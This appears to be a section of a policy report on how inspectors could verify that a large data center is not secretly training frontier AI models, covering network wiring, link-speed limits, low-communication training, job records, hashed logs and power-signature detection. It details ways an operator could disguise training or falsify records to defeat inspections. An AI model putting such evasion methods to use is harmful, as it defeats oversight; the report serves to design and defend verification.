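Power readings cannot show whether 1,400 busy racks are training one model together or doing 1,400 separate jobs. The wiring between the racks is better evidence, because a large training run usually needs far more traffic between racks than answering customers' requests does. If the operator declares that the example site cannot support a large joint training run, inspectors can test the claim without seeing any model, data or code.

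### How accelerators share a training run

In each step of training, the accelerators compute a correction, or gradient, for every weight. One rack would take years to train a large model, so developers put copies of the model on many racks and give each copy different text, a method called data parallelism. After each step, the copies average their corrections so that they stay identical.

This averaging creates heavy traffic between racks. Suppose the example site trains a model of 10^12 weights, with one copy in each rack. At 2 bytes per correction, each rack sends 2 TB of corrections and receives 2 TB of averages per step. With one step every 10 seconds, each rack's traffic is 400 GB/s, counting both directions. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so a rack could process about 120,000 tokens in those 10 seconds.

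Tensor parallelism splits the computation within each of a model's layers among several accelerators, which have to combine their partial results several times per layer before they can continue. Suppose a model has 100 layers and represents each token between layers as 16,384 numbers of 2 bytes, and the accelerators combine results four times per layer in each training step. If a rack of accelerators together processes 12,000 tokens a second, each accelerator has to send at least 157 GB/s. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside a rack, where the links are fastest.

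Pipeline parallelism places successive layers of a model on different groups of accelerators. For each token, one group sends 16,384 numbers to the next, which sends back a set of corrections of the same size.

Inference needs very little outside traffic. A group of accelerators that produces 100,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, sends 0.4 MB/s, a millionth of the data-parallel figure.

| Activity | What crosses the link | Traffic in the example |
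|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | corrections for all weights, every step | 400 GB/s per copy |
| Tensor parallelism | partial results, several times per layer | at least 157 GB/s per accelerator |
| Pipeline parallelism | one list of numbers per token, each way | about 0.8 GB/s per boundary |
| Text inference | the tokens themselves | 0.4 MB/s per group |

Scher and Thiergart found a similar gap for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 and trained mostly with 128 H100s for each copy of the model. They estimate that each copy needed 131 GB/s of bandwidth in each direction during training, while the same 128 chips would need about 85 KB/s for inference, roughly 1.5 million times less.

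### What inspectors look at

Inspectors start with the network diagram in the declaration and compare it with the equipment. Ansari notes that cloud providers already record how their GPUs are networked, so many operators should be able to supply a diagram easily.

| Item | What inspectors check | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | models, number and ports | spares in a storeroom |
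| Optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light | rated speed of each module | faster modules kept nearby |
| Cables | where both ends go | a second route under the floor |
| Port settings | speed limits, and which ports may exchange data | a change after the visit |
| Links leaving the building | fibres and the equipment at their ends | one fibre carrying dozens of channels |

A large cluster is hard to mistake for many small ones if the operator built it to run at full speed. Suppose each accelerator has one port to the network between racks that carries 400 gigabits per second (50 GB/s) in each direction, and each switch has 128 such ports. Connecting all 100,800 accelerators at full speed would take three levels of switches, with 1,575 next to the racks, 1,575 above those and 788 at the top. The network would also need about 300,000 cables, with an optical module at each end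 of every fibre cable. A site divided into groups of one or two racks would not need the upper two levels or the roughly 200,000 cables that lead to them.

A partly connected site is harder to judge. Inspectors can add up the capacity of every link that leaves each declared group, including storage and management links, since training traffic could use those too. A low cable count does not rule out training. The example model needs 200 GB/s in each direction per rack, which four of the rack's 72 ports could carry if the transfers took place while the accelerators were computing. The operator could then remove 94 percent of the cables and still train at nearly full speed.

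Random sampling would probably miss so few cables. About five racks could perform 10^25 FLOP in a year, and they would need only 20 connected ports in total. If inspectors checked 300 of the site's 100,800 ports at random, they would have about a 6 percent chance of finding one of the 20. Looking at the outside ports of every rack would be better and, at a minute per rack, would take three teams about a day.

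Port settings are weak evidence because an engineer can lift a speed limit across the whole site from a keyboard after inspectors leave and restore it before they return. Missing cables take longer to replace. At five minutes per cable, 50 technicians would need about 63 eight-hour days to rebuild the full network. But if the switches were still in place, the same technicians could reconnect four ports on every rack in a little over nine hours. Besides sealing the empty ports, inspectors should therefore ask the operator to remove surplus switches and modules from the site.

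Links leaving the building matter because another site could use them to join a training run. A site that handles only text needs little outside capacity. Inference takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a rack running the example model could process at most 36,000 tokens a second. At that rate, all 1,400 racks together would exchange about 0.2 GB/s, or 1.6 gigabits per second (arithmetic). An operator might have good reasons for much more capacity, such as backups or customers who send video, but should be able to name them.

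### Limiting the links between groups

US regulation has already used network speed to define a large cluster. Under a 2023 executive order, cloud companies had to report a cluster only if it exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had networking above 100 gigabits per second, as Ansari recounts. The example site would have met both conditions with the ports assumed above. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

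Scher and Thiergart propose a limit on network speed that inspectors can check. Each group of about 128 accelerators could exchange data with everything outside it at no more than 1 megabit per second in each direction. At that speed, sending the example model's corrections from a single training step would take 185 days. They present the 1-megabit limit as an illustration and say that setting a real one would require extensive discussion with AI developers.

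The limit would also slow pipeline parallelism. Scher and Thiergart consider an operator who claims to be running 128 separate inference groups but secretly uses each one as a stage of a single huge model. If the model represented each token with only 5,000 numbers, the links would carry 12.5 tokens a second. Even with a hundredfold improvement from compression and other techniques, training would run about 2,000 times slower than it did for Llama.

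A strict limit would make it hard to load a model onto a group, since Llama would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a physical switch that allows full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Cameras and random inspections would show the switch's position. Scher and Thiergart would also enclose each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could bypass the cables.

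Scher and Thiergart's proposal draws on a 2024 idea from Kulp and colleagues, in which the manufacturer builds accelerators as a "fixed set" that can communicate at high speed only with one another. An operator could not undo this by plugging in a cable, but the restriction would depend on the security of the chips and would not cover accelerators already in use. Scher and Thiergart's version works with existing accelerators, and the parties can relax it if they change the agreement. However, a state that abandons the agreement can quickly restore the fast links.

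### Training with less communication

Newer training methods weaken the case for relying on slow links. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then sends the total change in its weights. The groups average these changes, use the result to update a shared copy, and start the next round from that copy. Exchanging every 500 steps instead of every step would cut the example's traffic from 400 GB/s to 0.8 GB/s.

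Long intervals between exchanges let the copies drift apart, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that averaging them then produces a less useful update. The effect is large in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), which trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on eight groups. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 18.65 when the groups exchanged every 100 steps, 22.67 at 500 steps and 28.17 at 1,000. But on the slower of two connections, the share of time spent computing rose from 36 to 74 and then 85 percent, so the operator has to choose between idle accelerators and a worse model.

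Other methods avoid much of this loss by exchanging smaller pieces more often. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides a model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step, so each fragment is at most 24 steps out of date. With eight groups, a model of 5 billion weights trained this way averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for ordinary training, and the training used about 100 times less bandwidth. The method also matched ordinary training on a model of 9 billion weights. The results for more than a million chips come from simulated failures, and the real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips.

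Douillard and colleagues developed the method mainly to keep training going when hardware breaks, and honest developers have the same reason to adopt it. If they do, slow links between groups will be weaker evidence that a site only does inference.

The largest public runs of this kind have connected groups over the internet.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Total training (arithmetic) | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
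| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | every 100 steps |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | every step, with reduced traffic |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | every 30 steps |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) described its training run in March as the largest of its kind. About 17 participants contributed to each round on average, most of them with eight Nvidia B200s. In each round they computed for 20 minutes, then exchanged results for 70 seconds over connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The accelerators were therefore busy about 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.1 percent for INTELLECT-1.

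The loss in model quality is harder to measure. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, slightly above the 65.5 of K2, a model of similar size trained in one data center. K2 did better on some other tests and was trained on more text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are not controlled. *ImportAI 449* called Covenant-72B perhaps "a bit old fashioned" for 2026.

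Larger projects exist, but the public evidence for them is weaker. 0G, a company that promotes a method called DiLoCoX, says the method has scaled to 107 billion weights and communicates 357 times more efficiently than ordinary training. 0G presents DiLoCoX as a training framework, not a finished model. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a trillion-weight run on the network that had produced Covenant-72B.

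These runs are still small. The example site could match Covenant-72B's total computation in about 80 minutes. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, the largest internet runs before Covenant-72B used about 1,000 times less computation than leading centralized ones. But they were small mostly because the people who ran them had limited resources. A state working inside its own data center would have full racks and private fibre, so the public record probably understates what it could do.

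### Testing the 1-megabit limit

The Covenant-72B team also compressed what it sent. Of every 4,096 differences, each participant sent only the 64 largest and carried much of the remainder into the next round. Each value sent took 2 bits, plus 12 for its position, or about 0.22 bits per weight overall. Lidin and colleagues report more than 146-fold compression, which is relative to 32-bit numbers. Relative to the 16-bit numbers in the example, it is about 73-fold.

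If the example model could use this compression in both directions and exchange every 500 steps, its traffic would fall to about 11 MB/s per copy. That is about 30 times the inference group's traffic, down from a million times. No published trial combines these methods at that scale, so the estimate assumes a cheater could do more than anyone has demonstrated, which is appropriate for a safety limit. Scher and Thiergart similarly assumed a 10,000-fold overall saving for Llama in arriving at 1 megabit per second.

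Under that limit, sending one 27 GB compressed update would take about 61 hours, while the 500 steps before it would take only 1.4 hours to compute. Training would be about 44 times slower, but that may not be slow enough for a site this large. At full speed, the example site needs 28 hours for 10^25 FLOP, so the slowed run would take about 51 days. The racks could also serve customers while the updates were being sent.

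The resulting model might be poor, because the run would consist of about 20 exchanges among 1,400 copies of the model, whereas Covenant-72B's training combined about 17 copies at a time over thousands of exchanges. Still, negotiators should consider the size of the site when setting the limit, because a slowdown that stops training at a small site may only hinder it at a large one.

The 48-hour switch creates another loophole, because the site could complete 20 exchanges in 20 full-speed periods, or about 40 days, without using the slow links. Loading a model requires only inward traffic, so the equipment could keep the outward limit on during those periods. Scher and Thiergart already favour separate limits for each direction.

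### What the limit costs honest operators

An ordinary chatbot could narrowly stay within the limit. A rack producing 36,000 tokens a second would send 144 KB/s at 4 bytes per token, slightly over the limit. Packing each token into 17 bits, as Scher and Thiergart assume, would reduce this to 77 KB/s.

Inference that moves data between racks would suffer much more. Some operators process customers' prompts on one group of accelerators and generate the replies on another. The first group has to send the second its key-value cache, which holds intermediate results, so that the second doesn't have to process the prompt again. For a model with Covenant-72B's design, the cache takes about 0.33 MB per token, so a 2,000-token prompt produces 0.66 GB. Sending that takes about 13 milliseconds through a 400-gigabit port and 87 minutes at 1 megabit per second. The operator would have to do both jobs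 inside one group, which may leave some accelerators idle when the mix of work changes.

A model too large for one group's memory could not run efficiently. Images and video are also a problem, since a 1 MB picture would occupy the outgoing link for eight seconds. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how to solve this, but they suggest keeping most groups to text and placing extra oversight on the few that handle other media. These restrictions seem acceptable for a site that serves a text model of moderate size, but they would be hard to impose on a cloud company whose customers run many kinds of work.

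### What the wiring can still rule out

Inspectors can be most certain about a group of accelerators with no usable link to any other group. A group of 128 accelerators at the example site's speed can perform at most about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, so it would need two and a half years for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Clever training methods cannot change this, because it depends only on the number of accelerators, their speed and the time. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, however, the same group could exceed it in about 90 days, and inspectors would have to ask for smaller groups or check how the operator used each group.

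If groups have even a slow connection, what they could train together depends on the best training method available. Inspectors can rule out ordinary data-parallel training across links of 1 megabit per second, but they may not be able to rule out an unpublished method that needs little communication, so the limit would need regular review. Scher and Thiergart also warn that future developers may spend most of a model's training budget on generating text for it to learn from. That work is inference, and groups could do it separately without exceeding the limit.

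A site may need fast links just to serve very large models, so the links alone don't show that its operator has trained anything. The network taps that Baker and colleagues propose could show how the operator uses the links. Without such measurements, inspectors at a fully connected site have to rely on the operator's records of which jobs ran on which racks.

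## Reviewing job records and workload logs

A large data center has to keep job records to operate. The job scheduler, the software that assigns accelerators to tasks, must track which accelerators are free. Customers expect itemised bills, and technicians need to know which server failed overnight. Inspectors can start from these records without installing anything.

| Record | What it usually contains | Who usually keeps it |
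|---|---|---|
| Scheduler database | user, accelerators, start, end and how the job ended | cluster operators |
| Accelerator monitoring | utilisation, temperature, power, memory errors | cluster operators or hardware supplier |
| Storage counters | data each server reads and writes | storage team |
| Network counters | data passing through each port | network team |
| Fault and repair tickets | what broke, when, and what replaced it | technicians |
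| Invoices | accelerator-hours charged | finance staff and the customer |

An accelerator-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour. Baker and colleagues note that it is the industry's standard unit for billing.

Published records from two clusters show what inspectors could expect to find. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 Nvidia B200s that trained Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion weights. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes 800 H100s that a Japanese project used to adapt language models to medicine. The B200 cluster recorded readings every 30 seconds and accumulated about 126 GB in 55 days. The example site has 200 times as many accelerators, so it would accumulate about 25 TB in the same period, which would fit on one of the Japanese cluster's 30.72 TB drives.

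Job records are much better at showing how much computing took place than what it was for. *OmniPilot* (2026) examined 500,000 jobs in a shared cluster's scheduler database and identified only 903 that seemed to run software like vLLM, a program for serving language models. The database recorded utilisation and exit states but not the model, number format or speed. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the job scripts, which might have revealed more. Inspectors would often have to make the same choice between protecting privacy and learning what a job was for.

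### Reading one scheduler entry

Suppose the example site's scheduler database contains this invented entry.

| Field | Value | What an inspector can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Job number | 5530918 | numbers normally run in sequence, so a gap may mean a deleted entry |
| User and project | user 214, "assistant-refresh" | labels that the operator or user chose |
| Accelerators | 7,200, in racks 301–400 | 100 full racks |
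| Start | 3 March, 09:00 | compare with power readings for those racks |
| End | 10 March, 09:00 | 168 hours, or 1.21 million accelerator-hours |
| Exit state | cancelled by user | a person stopped the job |
| Average utilisation | 97 percent | the accelerators were almost never idle |
| Continues from | job 5498077 | the job resumed earlier work |

At the site's assumed speed, this job could have performed about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of a 10^25 limit. The last line matters most because, if the job continued two others of the same size, the three together could have reached 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the limit.

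A job recorded as "cancelled" may still have produced a usable model. At the Japanese cluster, cancelled jobs accounted for 73.5 percent of all GPU time. Konishi and colleagues explain that developers often set a generous maximum length for a training run and stop it once the model no longer improves. Failed jobs made up 16.9 percent of all jobs there but used only 0.3 percent of the GPU time.

The utilisation figure is also easy to misread because it usually measures how much of the time a chip was busy, not how much of its arithmetic capacity it used. The Japanese cluster's jobs on 17 to 32 servers had a median utilisation of 98.4 percent, yet its benchmark training runs achieved 36 to 41 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic speed.

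The most suspicious part of the entry is the job's week-long run without a stop. Lablup recounts that Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, 7,200 accelerators working together would have about 24 interruptions in a week. The training software may have restarted the work each time without ending the job, or the racks may have been doing separate tasks. Inspectors should ask for the job's own log, which ought to show any restarts.

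### What a large training run looks like

A large training run rarely appears as one long job. The Solar Open team trained on 60 of its 63 servers, in sessions that filled 96.6 percent of the period studied. But the scheduler recorded 224 multi-server sessions in 73 days. Many failed before training began, and the longest lasted 9.3 days. An inspector searching for a single job lasting months would have missed the run.

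The storage counters show a more regular pattern. The developers periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights and the other information needed to resume training. On the B200 cluster, utilisation stayed above 99 percent except for short dips about every two hours and 13 minutes, when the servers saved a checkpoint and the storage system recorded a burst of writing. Lablup counted 523 checkpoints in 55 days from these bursts alone. After a restart, the servers typically spent about half an hour reading data back. The interval between checkpoints changed to 3.3 hours and then 1.4 hours when the team moved to longer training texts, so stages of training were visible in the counters without access to the model.

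Failures also help distinguish training from inference, because one broken accelerator can stop an entire training run, while separate inference groups keep running when one fails. If thousands of accelerators declared as independent inference groups keep stopping at the same moment, inspectors should ask why. A declared training run with hardly any failures would also be odd. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) cites more than 100 failures in one ByteDance training run that lasted several weeks. At Meta's rate, a training run using the full example site would be interrupted every 30 minutes.

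Inspectors can cover most of the computing by reading only the entries for the largest jobs. At the Japanese cluster, jobs on 17 or more servers made up 3.3 percent of all jobs but used 73.3 percent of the GPU time. Single-server jobs made up 76.9 percent of all jobs and used 1.8 percent of the GPU time.

### Carrying out the review

The operator commits to a fixed copy of the year's records before the inspectors draw days at random. By the formula used for counting accelerators, drawing 35 of the 365 days gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one day of a 30-day run. For a run that used the whole site for only two days, inspectors would need to draw more than 280 days to have the same chance. Software can easily add up the scheduler entries for every day, so inspectors should use random selection only for the slower work of comparing different records.

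For each day, the team adds up the accelerator-hours of all jobs, counting only the part of each job that falls within that day. It then adds the hours when accelerators were idle or under repair. The total for the example site should be 2.42 million accelerator-hours, and no rack can contribute more than 1,728. If two entries assign the same accelerator to different jobs at the same time, the team should find out whether the jobs shared it or one entry is wrong.

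Some small jobs may exist only to keep a server out of use. Operators of the B200 cluster ran single-server sessions on suspect servers so that the scheduler would not include them in the main training run. One server had such sessions for the whole time it was excluded. A dishonest operator could log a real computation as one of these placeholders, but the rack's power readings should show that the server was busy.

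The team next traces each large job beyond the chosen day, back to the start of training and forward to the last checkpoint. It also looks for jobs that share a user, project, dataset or checkpoint.

The slowest part is comparing records from different teams. Five organizations ran the B200 cluster, with separate companies handling the model, the cloud service, the scheduling software, the hardware and the storage. For each checkpoint, the servers' counters and the storage system's counters both recorded 20.55 GB per server. If the invented job saved checkpoints as often as Solar Open did, the storage counters should show about 75 bursts of writes from racks 301 to 400. If they show none, either the job was not training a model or it was saving its checkpoints somewhere else.

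Inspectors can also compare the amount of data written with the growth in storage use. On the B200 cluster, 523 checkpoints of about 1.3 TB each come to roughly 680 TB, but storage use grew by only about 510 TB. Staff may have deleted old checkpoints, which an inspector could check by asking for the deletion log.

An honest operator's records will sometimes disagree. Lablup found 23 abnormal endings in the training software's records but 17 failures in the hardware records, because one system counted interrupted sessions and the other counted faults. At the Japanese cluster, staff cancelled some jobs by hand after a hardware fault, so the scheduler did not list them as failures. The fault reports came partly from chat messages with imprecise times. The cluster's network counters combined the traffic of all jobs in half the cluster, so they could not show how much any one job had sent. Before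 the visit, inspectors should learn what each system counts, and they should investigate a mismatch rather than treat it as proof of cheating.

### Registries and training transcripts

Scher and Thiergart distinguish two kinds of record that an agreement could require.

| | Low-detail registry | Training transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | training or inference, model, project, size of each workload | checkpoints, data, settings, random seed and anything else needed to repeat the training |
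| What inspectors can do | add up declared use and look for linked jobs | repeat parts of the training and compare the results |
| What it reveals | product plans, customers and the scale of each project | the model itself and how to make it |
| Main weakness | easy to fill with plausible false entries | hard to examine without exposing secrets |

A competitor could learn from a registry alone that a company had begun training a larger model and when the training might finish. A transcript is far more sensitive because it includes the final checkpoint, which a thief could use to run the model. Scher and Thiergart would therefore keep transcripts encrypted except inside a data center that both sides trust. They think operators could start keeping transcripts within a year, but that setting up a trusted facility to examine them could take one to six years.

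It makes sense to ask for registries at the data center and transcripts at the company that trained the model. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, assign transcript audits to inspections of AI developers. They think data center inspections could probably detect unauthorised training only if the chips logged their own activity. A landlord or cloud company also may not have the transcript. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) considers direct access by cloud companies to customers' code and data undesirable, although detailed checks nearly always depend on some knowledge of them.

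Inference produces no training transcript, but inspectors may want a record of the prompts and replies. At full output, the example site's text would take up only about 17 TB of storage a day, so the main obstacle is confidentiality. Baker and colleagues point out that some AI companies offer to store none of a customer's data. Large customers could keep their own records and produce them on request, or the operator could store data for only a few days. Very small customers could be exempt, as long as inspectors checked a sample of them to confirm their size.

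### Compute accounting at the example site

If verified uses account for 95 percent of the example site's 2.42 million accelerator-hours a day, about 121,000 a day remain unexplained. Over a year, that adds up to 44 million accelerator-hours, or 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. This is more than enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which needs 27.8 million accelerator-hours.

| Unexplained share | Accelerator-hours a year | Equivalent computation | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
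|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 8.8 million | 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP | over 3 years |
| 5 percent | 44 million | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 230 days |
| 10 percent | 88 million | 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 115 days |

If a reviewer accepts records that explain only 95 percent of hours each month, the unexplained hours could add up to enough for a forbidden run. Inspectors therefore need to keep a running total of those hours from one visit to the next.

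An honest site may struggle to account for more than 95 percent of its computing capacity. By our calculation, Solar Open's training used about 92 percent of its cluster's capacity, after subtracting the three servers outside the run and the gaps between sessions. At the example site, the remaining 8 percent would amount to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP a year, whether that capacity was idle, broken or running small jobs.

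So far, this calculation accepts the declared length of each job. Baker and colleagues describe a stricter method that asks how long the declared work should have taken:

accelerator-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × efficiency)

Efficiency is the share of peak speed that goes into necessary arithmetic. Suppose the operator says the invented job did 3 × 10^24 training operations. At the example site's useful speed, which already includes efficiency, that should take about 833,000 accelerator-hours. The job used 1.21 million, which leaves about 376,000 unexplained. That is more than three times the site's 5 percent remainder for a day.

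The extra hours could have gone to a hidden computation, or the operator's software could be slow. Baker and colleagues say that training commonly reaches about 50 percent of peak speed. If inspectors had assumed this for the Japanese cluster's benchmark runs, they could not have explained 18 to 28 percent of the accelerator-hours, although nobody was hiding anything. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming an efficiency that operators can achieve in practice and helping them reach it. Even so, this method seems unlikely to confirm 95 percent of use at a site with many kinds of work.

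An operator could also claim to have repeated calculations while using the time for something else. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 10^25 FLOP but uses 1.5 × 10^25 because of this. If half the example site's annual capacity went to declared training with the same proportion of repeated work, the repeated part would be about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the size of the forbidden run.

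Scher and Thiergart note that limits on the links between groups of accelerators avoid this difficulty. If the wiring prevents a group from joining a large run, inspectors don't have to explain every hour of its use. At the example site, accounting would work best alongside such limits, covering the racks that still have fast links.

### One run, many jobs

An operator could divide a run of 10^26 FLOP into 25 jobs of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, under different project names and users. Each job would then appear to comply with a limit of 10^25 FLOP. Splitting alone is not suspicious, since the Solar Open run was also spread over many sessions. Inspectors therefore need a rule for adding up the compute of related jobs.

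The natural rule is to count all the training that contributed to a model's weights. Each training job would have to start from random weights or from a declared checkpoint. Scher and Thiergart suggest generating the random weights from a declared seed, a number from which a verifier can reproduce them exactly. If a job secretly started from another job's checkpoint, its initial weights would not match the ones generated from the seed. The storage counters might also show the server loading a large file at the start.

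An operator could still disguise earlier computation as data. Baker and colleagues consider a training file that contains weights calculated in advance, which the program copies into the new model. The declared job would be genuine, but the total would leave out the computation used to produce those weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes future chips that would issue receipts for their work, and lists computation hidden in supposed training data as an open problem even for those chips. Inspectors would have to ask where large datasets came from, especially those generated by another AI model.

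### Preventing later changes with hashes

In an append-only log, the operator can add entries but can't alter old ones without leaving evidence. The operator can build one by calculating a hash, a short fingerprint of data, from each day's records and the previous day's hash. The operator sends each hash to the inspectors and keeps the records.

A toy version shows how each day's code depends on the job counts from earlier days. Suppose that each day the operator multiplies the previous code by 3, adds the number of jobs and keeps the last two digits. Starting from zero, days with 41, 27 and 36 jobs give the codes 41, 50 and 86. If the operator later changes the first day's count to 31, the codes become 31, 20 and 96. An inspector who holds only the final code, 86, can see that something has changed. Other job counts that also give 86 are easy to find, but nobody knows a practical way to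 find such matches for a modern hash function.

The operator should send the hashes daily, because it can rewrite any record whose hash it has not yet sent. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so a year of daily hashes would fill less than 12 kilobytes. A separate hash for each job would let the operator reveal one entry without revealing the rest of that day's records. Scheduler entries are short enough for someone to guess, so the operator should add a secret random number to each one before hashing it.

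*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes also hashing the data entering and leaving a cluster. A device would hash all the traffic passing through it, and the operator would keep the original inputs and outputs. Verifiers could check a hash of a few words of output with little computation, but they would have to store a great many such hashes. Checking a single hash of a month's traffic would require repeating the month's computation, though the hash would take almost no storage.

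Hashing the operator's logs lets inspectors detect later changes, but it cannot prevent false entries. If the operator records a training job as inference on 3 March and sends the hash that evening, the hash will still match the log a year later. Hashing still helps, because the operator has to choose its false account before it knows which days inspectors will examine. The account also has to agree with the storage counters, repair tickets and customers' invoices for that day, and several companies may hold those records. A state that could direct all of those companies might use one program to generate a consistent set of false records, so inspectors also need to check entries by taking measurements and re-running some of the work.

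## Testing the records by measurement and re-running

Suppose the scheduler at the example site lists racks 501 to 600 as running inference, that is, answering customers' requests. While those racks are running, inspectors can measure their electricity use and judge whether it looks like inference. For work that has already finished, they can have a sample re-run and compare the result with the record. Measurement exposes fewer secrets than re-running, but it covers only the hours when a meter was in place.

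### Recognising training from electricity use

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the accelerator runs examples through the model. In the backward pass, it computes corrections to the model's weights, and in the optimizer update, it applies them. Inference needs only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimizer update distinguishes training from inference most clearly, because the accelerator's current dips briefly during it, probably while the chip is mostly moving data to and from memory.

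*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test in which a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks in five-second traces. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, was trained on these traces to separate training, inference and other work. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020), Köhler and colleagues (2021) and Karimi and colleagues (2024) had already used power readings to identify programs on scientific computers. According to Kimpson, all three studies assumed an operator who wasn't trying to hide anything.

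*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used counters built into the GPU, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar figures once a second. The counters require no extra equipment, but the operator's own software reads them, so a dishonest operator could replay figures recorded during permitted work. The paper's results against a hardware operator hold only if the chips prevent such tampering, which Rahman and Tajdari say would take additional hardware protections.

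Fitting a probe to each of the example site's 100,800 accelerators would be an enormous job. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether one meter for a whole facility could be enough. The accelerators in a training run compute together and then exchange corrections, about once a second, so the facility's power rises and falls in a rhythm. The researchers wrote software that follows this rhythm even when its speed changes, and tested it on simulated data because they had no measurements from a real facility.

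| Study | What the researchers measured | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | nine built-in counters, on nine GPU models | 98.2% classified correctly | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | supply current of one H200, 10 million times a second | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | simulated power of a whole facility, 20 times a second | at least 96% of five-minute periods of training detected | 27% of five-minute periods detected, but 87% of runs within a day |

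Even a small error rate would produce many false alarms at a large site. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook about 3 percent of non-training work for training. At that rate, if every accelerator at the example site were serving customers, the classifier would still flag roughly 3,100 of them at any moment.

The host may also object to fast readings, because researchers have used physical signals of this kind to recover the designs and weights of neural networks. Gargiulo and Kulp found that they could keep only one in 256 readings, or about 39,000 a second, with little loss of accuracy. The facility method needs only two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less, but minute-long averages would erase the training rhythm.

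### What disguising a training run costs

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways to disguise training. They split the optimizer update into pieces, slowed the training down, mixed it with inference, and mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained only on the other three, and the classifier caught the first three at least 99 percent of the time. LoRA mixed with inference was much harder to catch because the update is so short. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in current restored most of the detection. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each, and five families still escaped detection more than 10 percent of the time.

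The four disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. That slowdown would seriously hurt a company racing its competitors, but it might not deter a state. At the example site, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take at most about 90 hours instead of 28. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that a state could easily tolerate training 20 percent more slowly if that made training look like inference.

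The best disguise against the facility meter was to vary the amount of work between weight updates, which made their rhythm irregular. This hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, Kimpson and colleagues still caught 87 percent of the disguised runs, but nearly all the others would have escaped their test however long it continued. The irregular updates also made learning less efficient. A small model of 30 million weights needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same quality. Nobody knows whether the increase is as large for frontier models.

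A small run at a large site is harder to find. Kimpson and colleagues tested runs that made up as little as 20 percent of the facility's AI load, but a run on 5,040 of the example site's accelerators would make up only 5 percent. If the run filled one hall, a meter on that hall would measure little else. An operator could avoid this by spreading the run over all 20 halls, making it only 5 percent of the load at every meter.

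Batteries between the accelerators and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm in power use. Some operators may install them just to protect the electricity grid from the swings. Inspectors should therefore put the meter between the accelerators and any batteries. They would also have to investigate false alarms from permitted work with a regular cycle, such as processing a large batch of documents.

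### Recording permitted work first

Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors read the code and record the power draw while the accelerators run an approved job. Afterwards, inspectors monitor only the power and ask about anything that differs from the recording. They then don't have to anticipate every disguise, because hidden training would have to resemble the approved job to escape notice, which is harder than merely not looking like training.

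Kimpson tested this on one H200 running a language model of 168 million weights, using 23.4 hours of recordings. His software learned what the current looked like when the chip was reading prompts, generating text or idle, then scored how unusual each five-second window was. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It also detected all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

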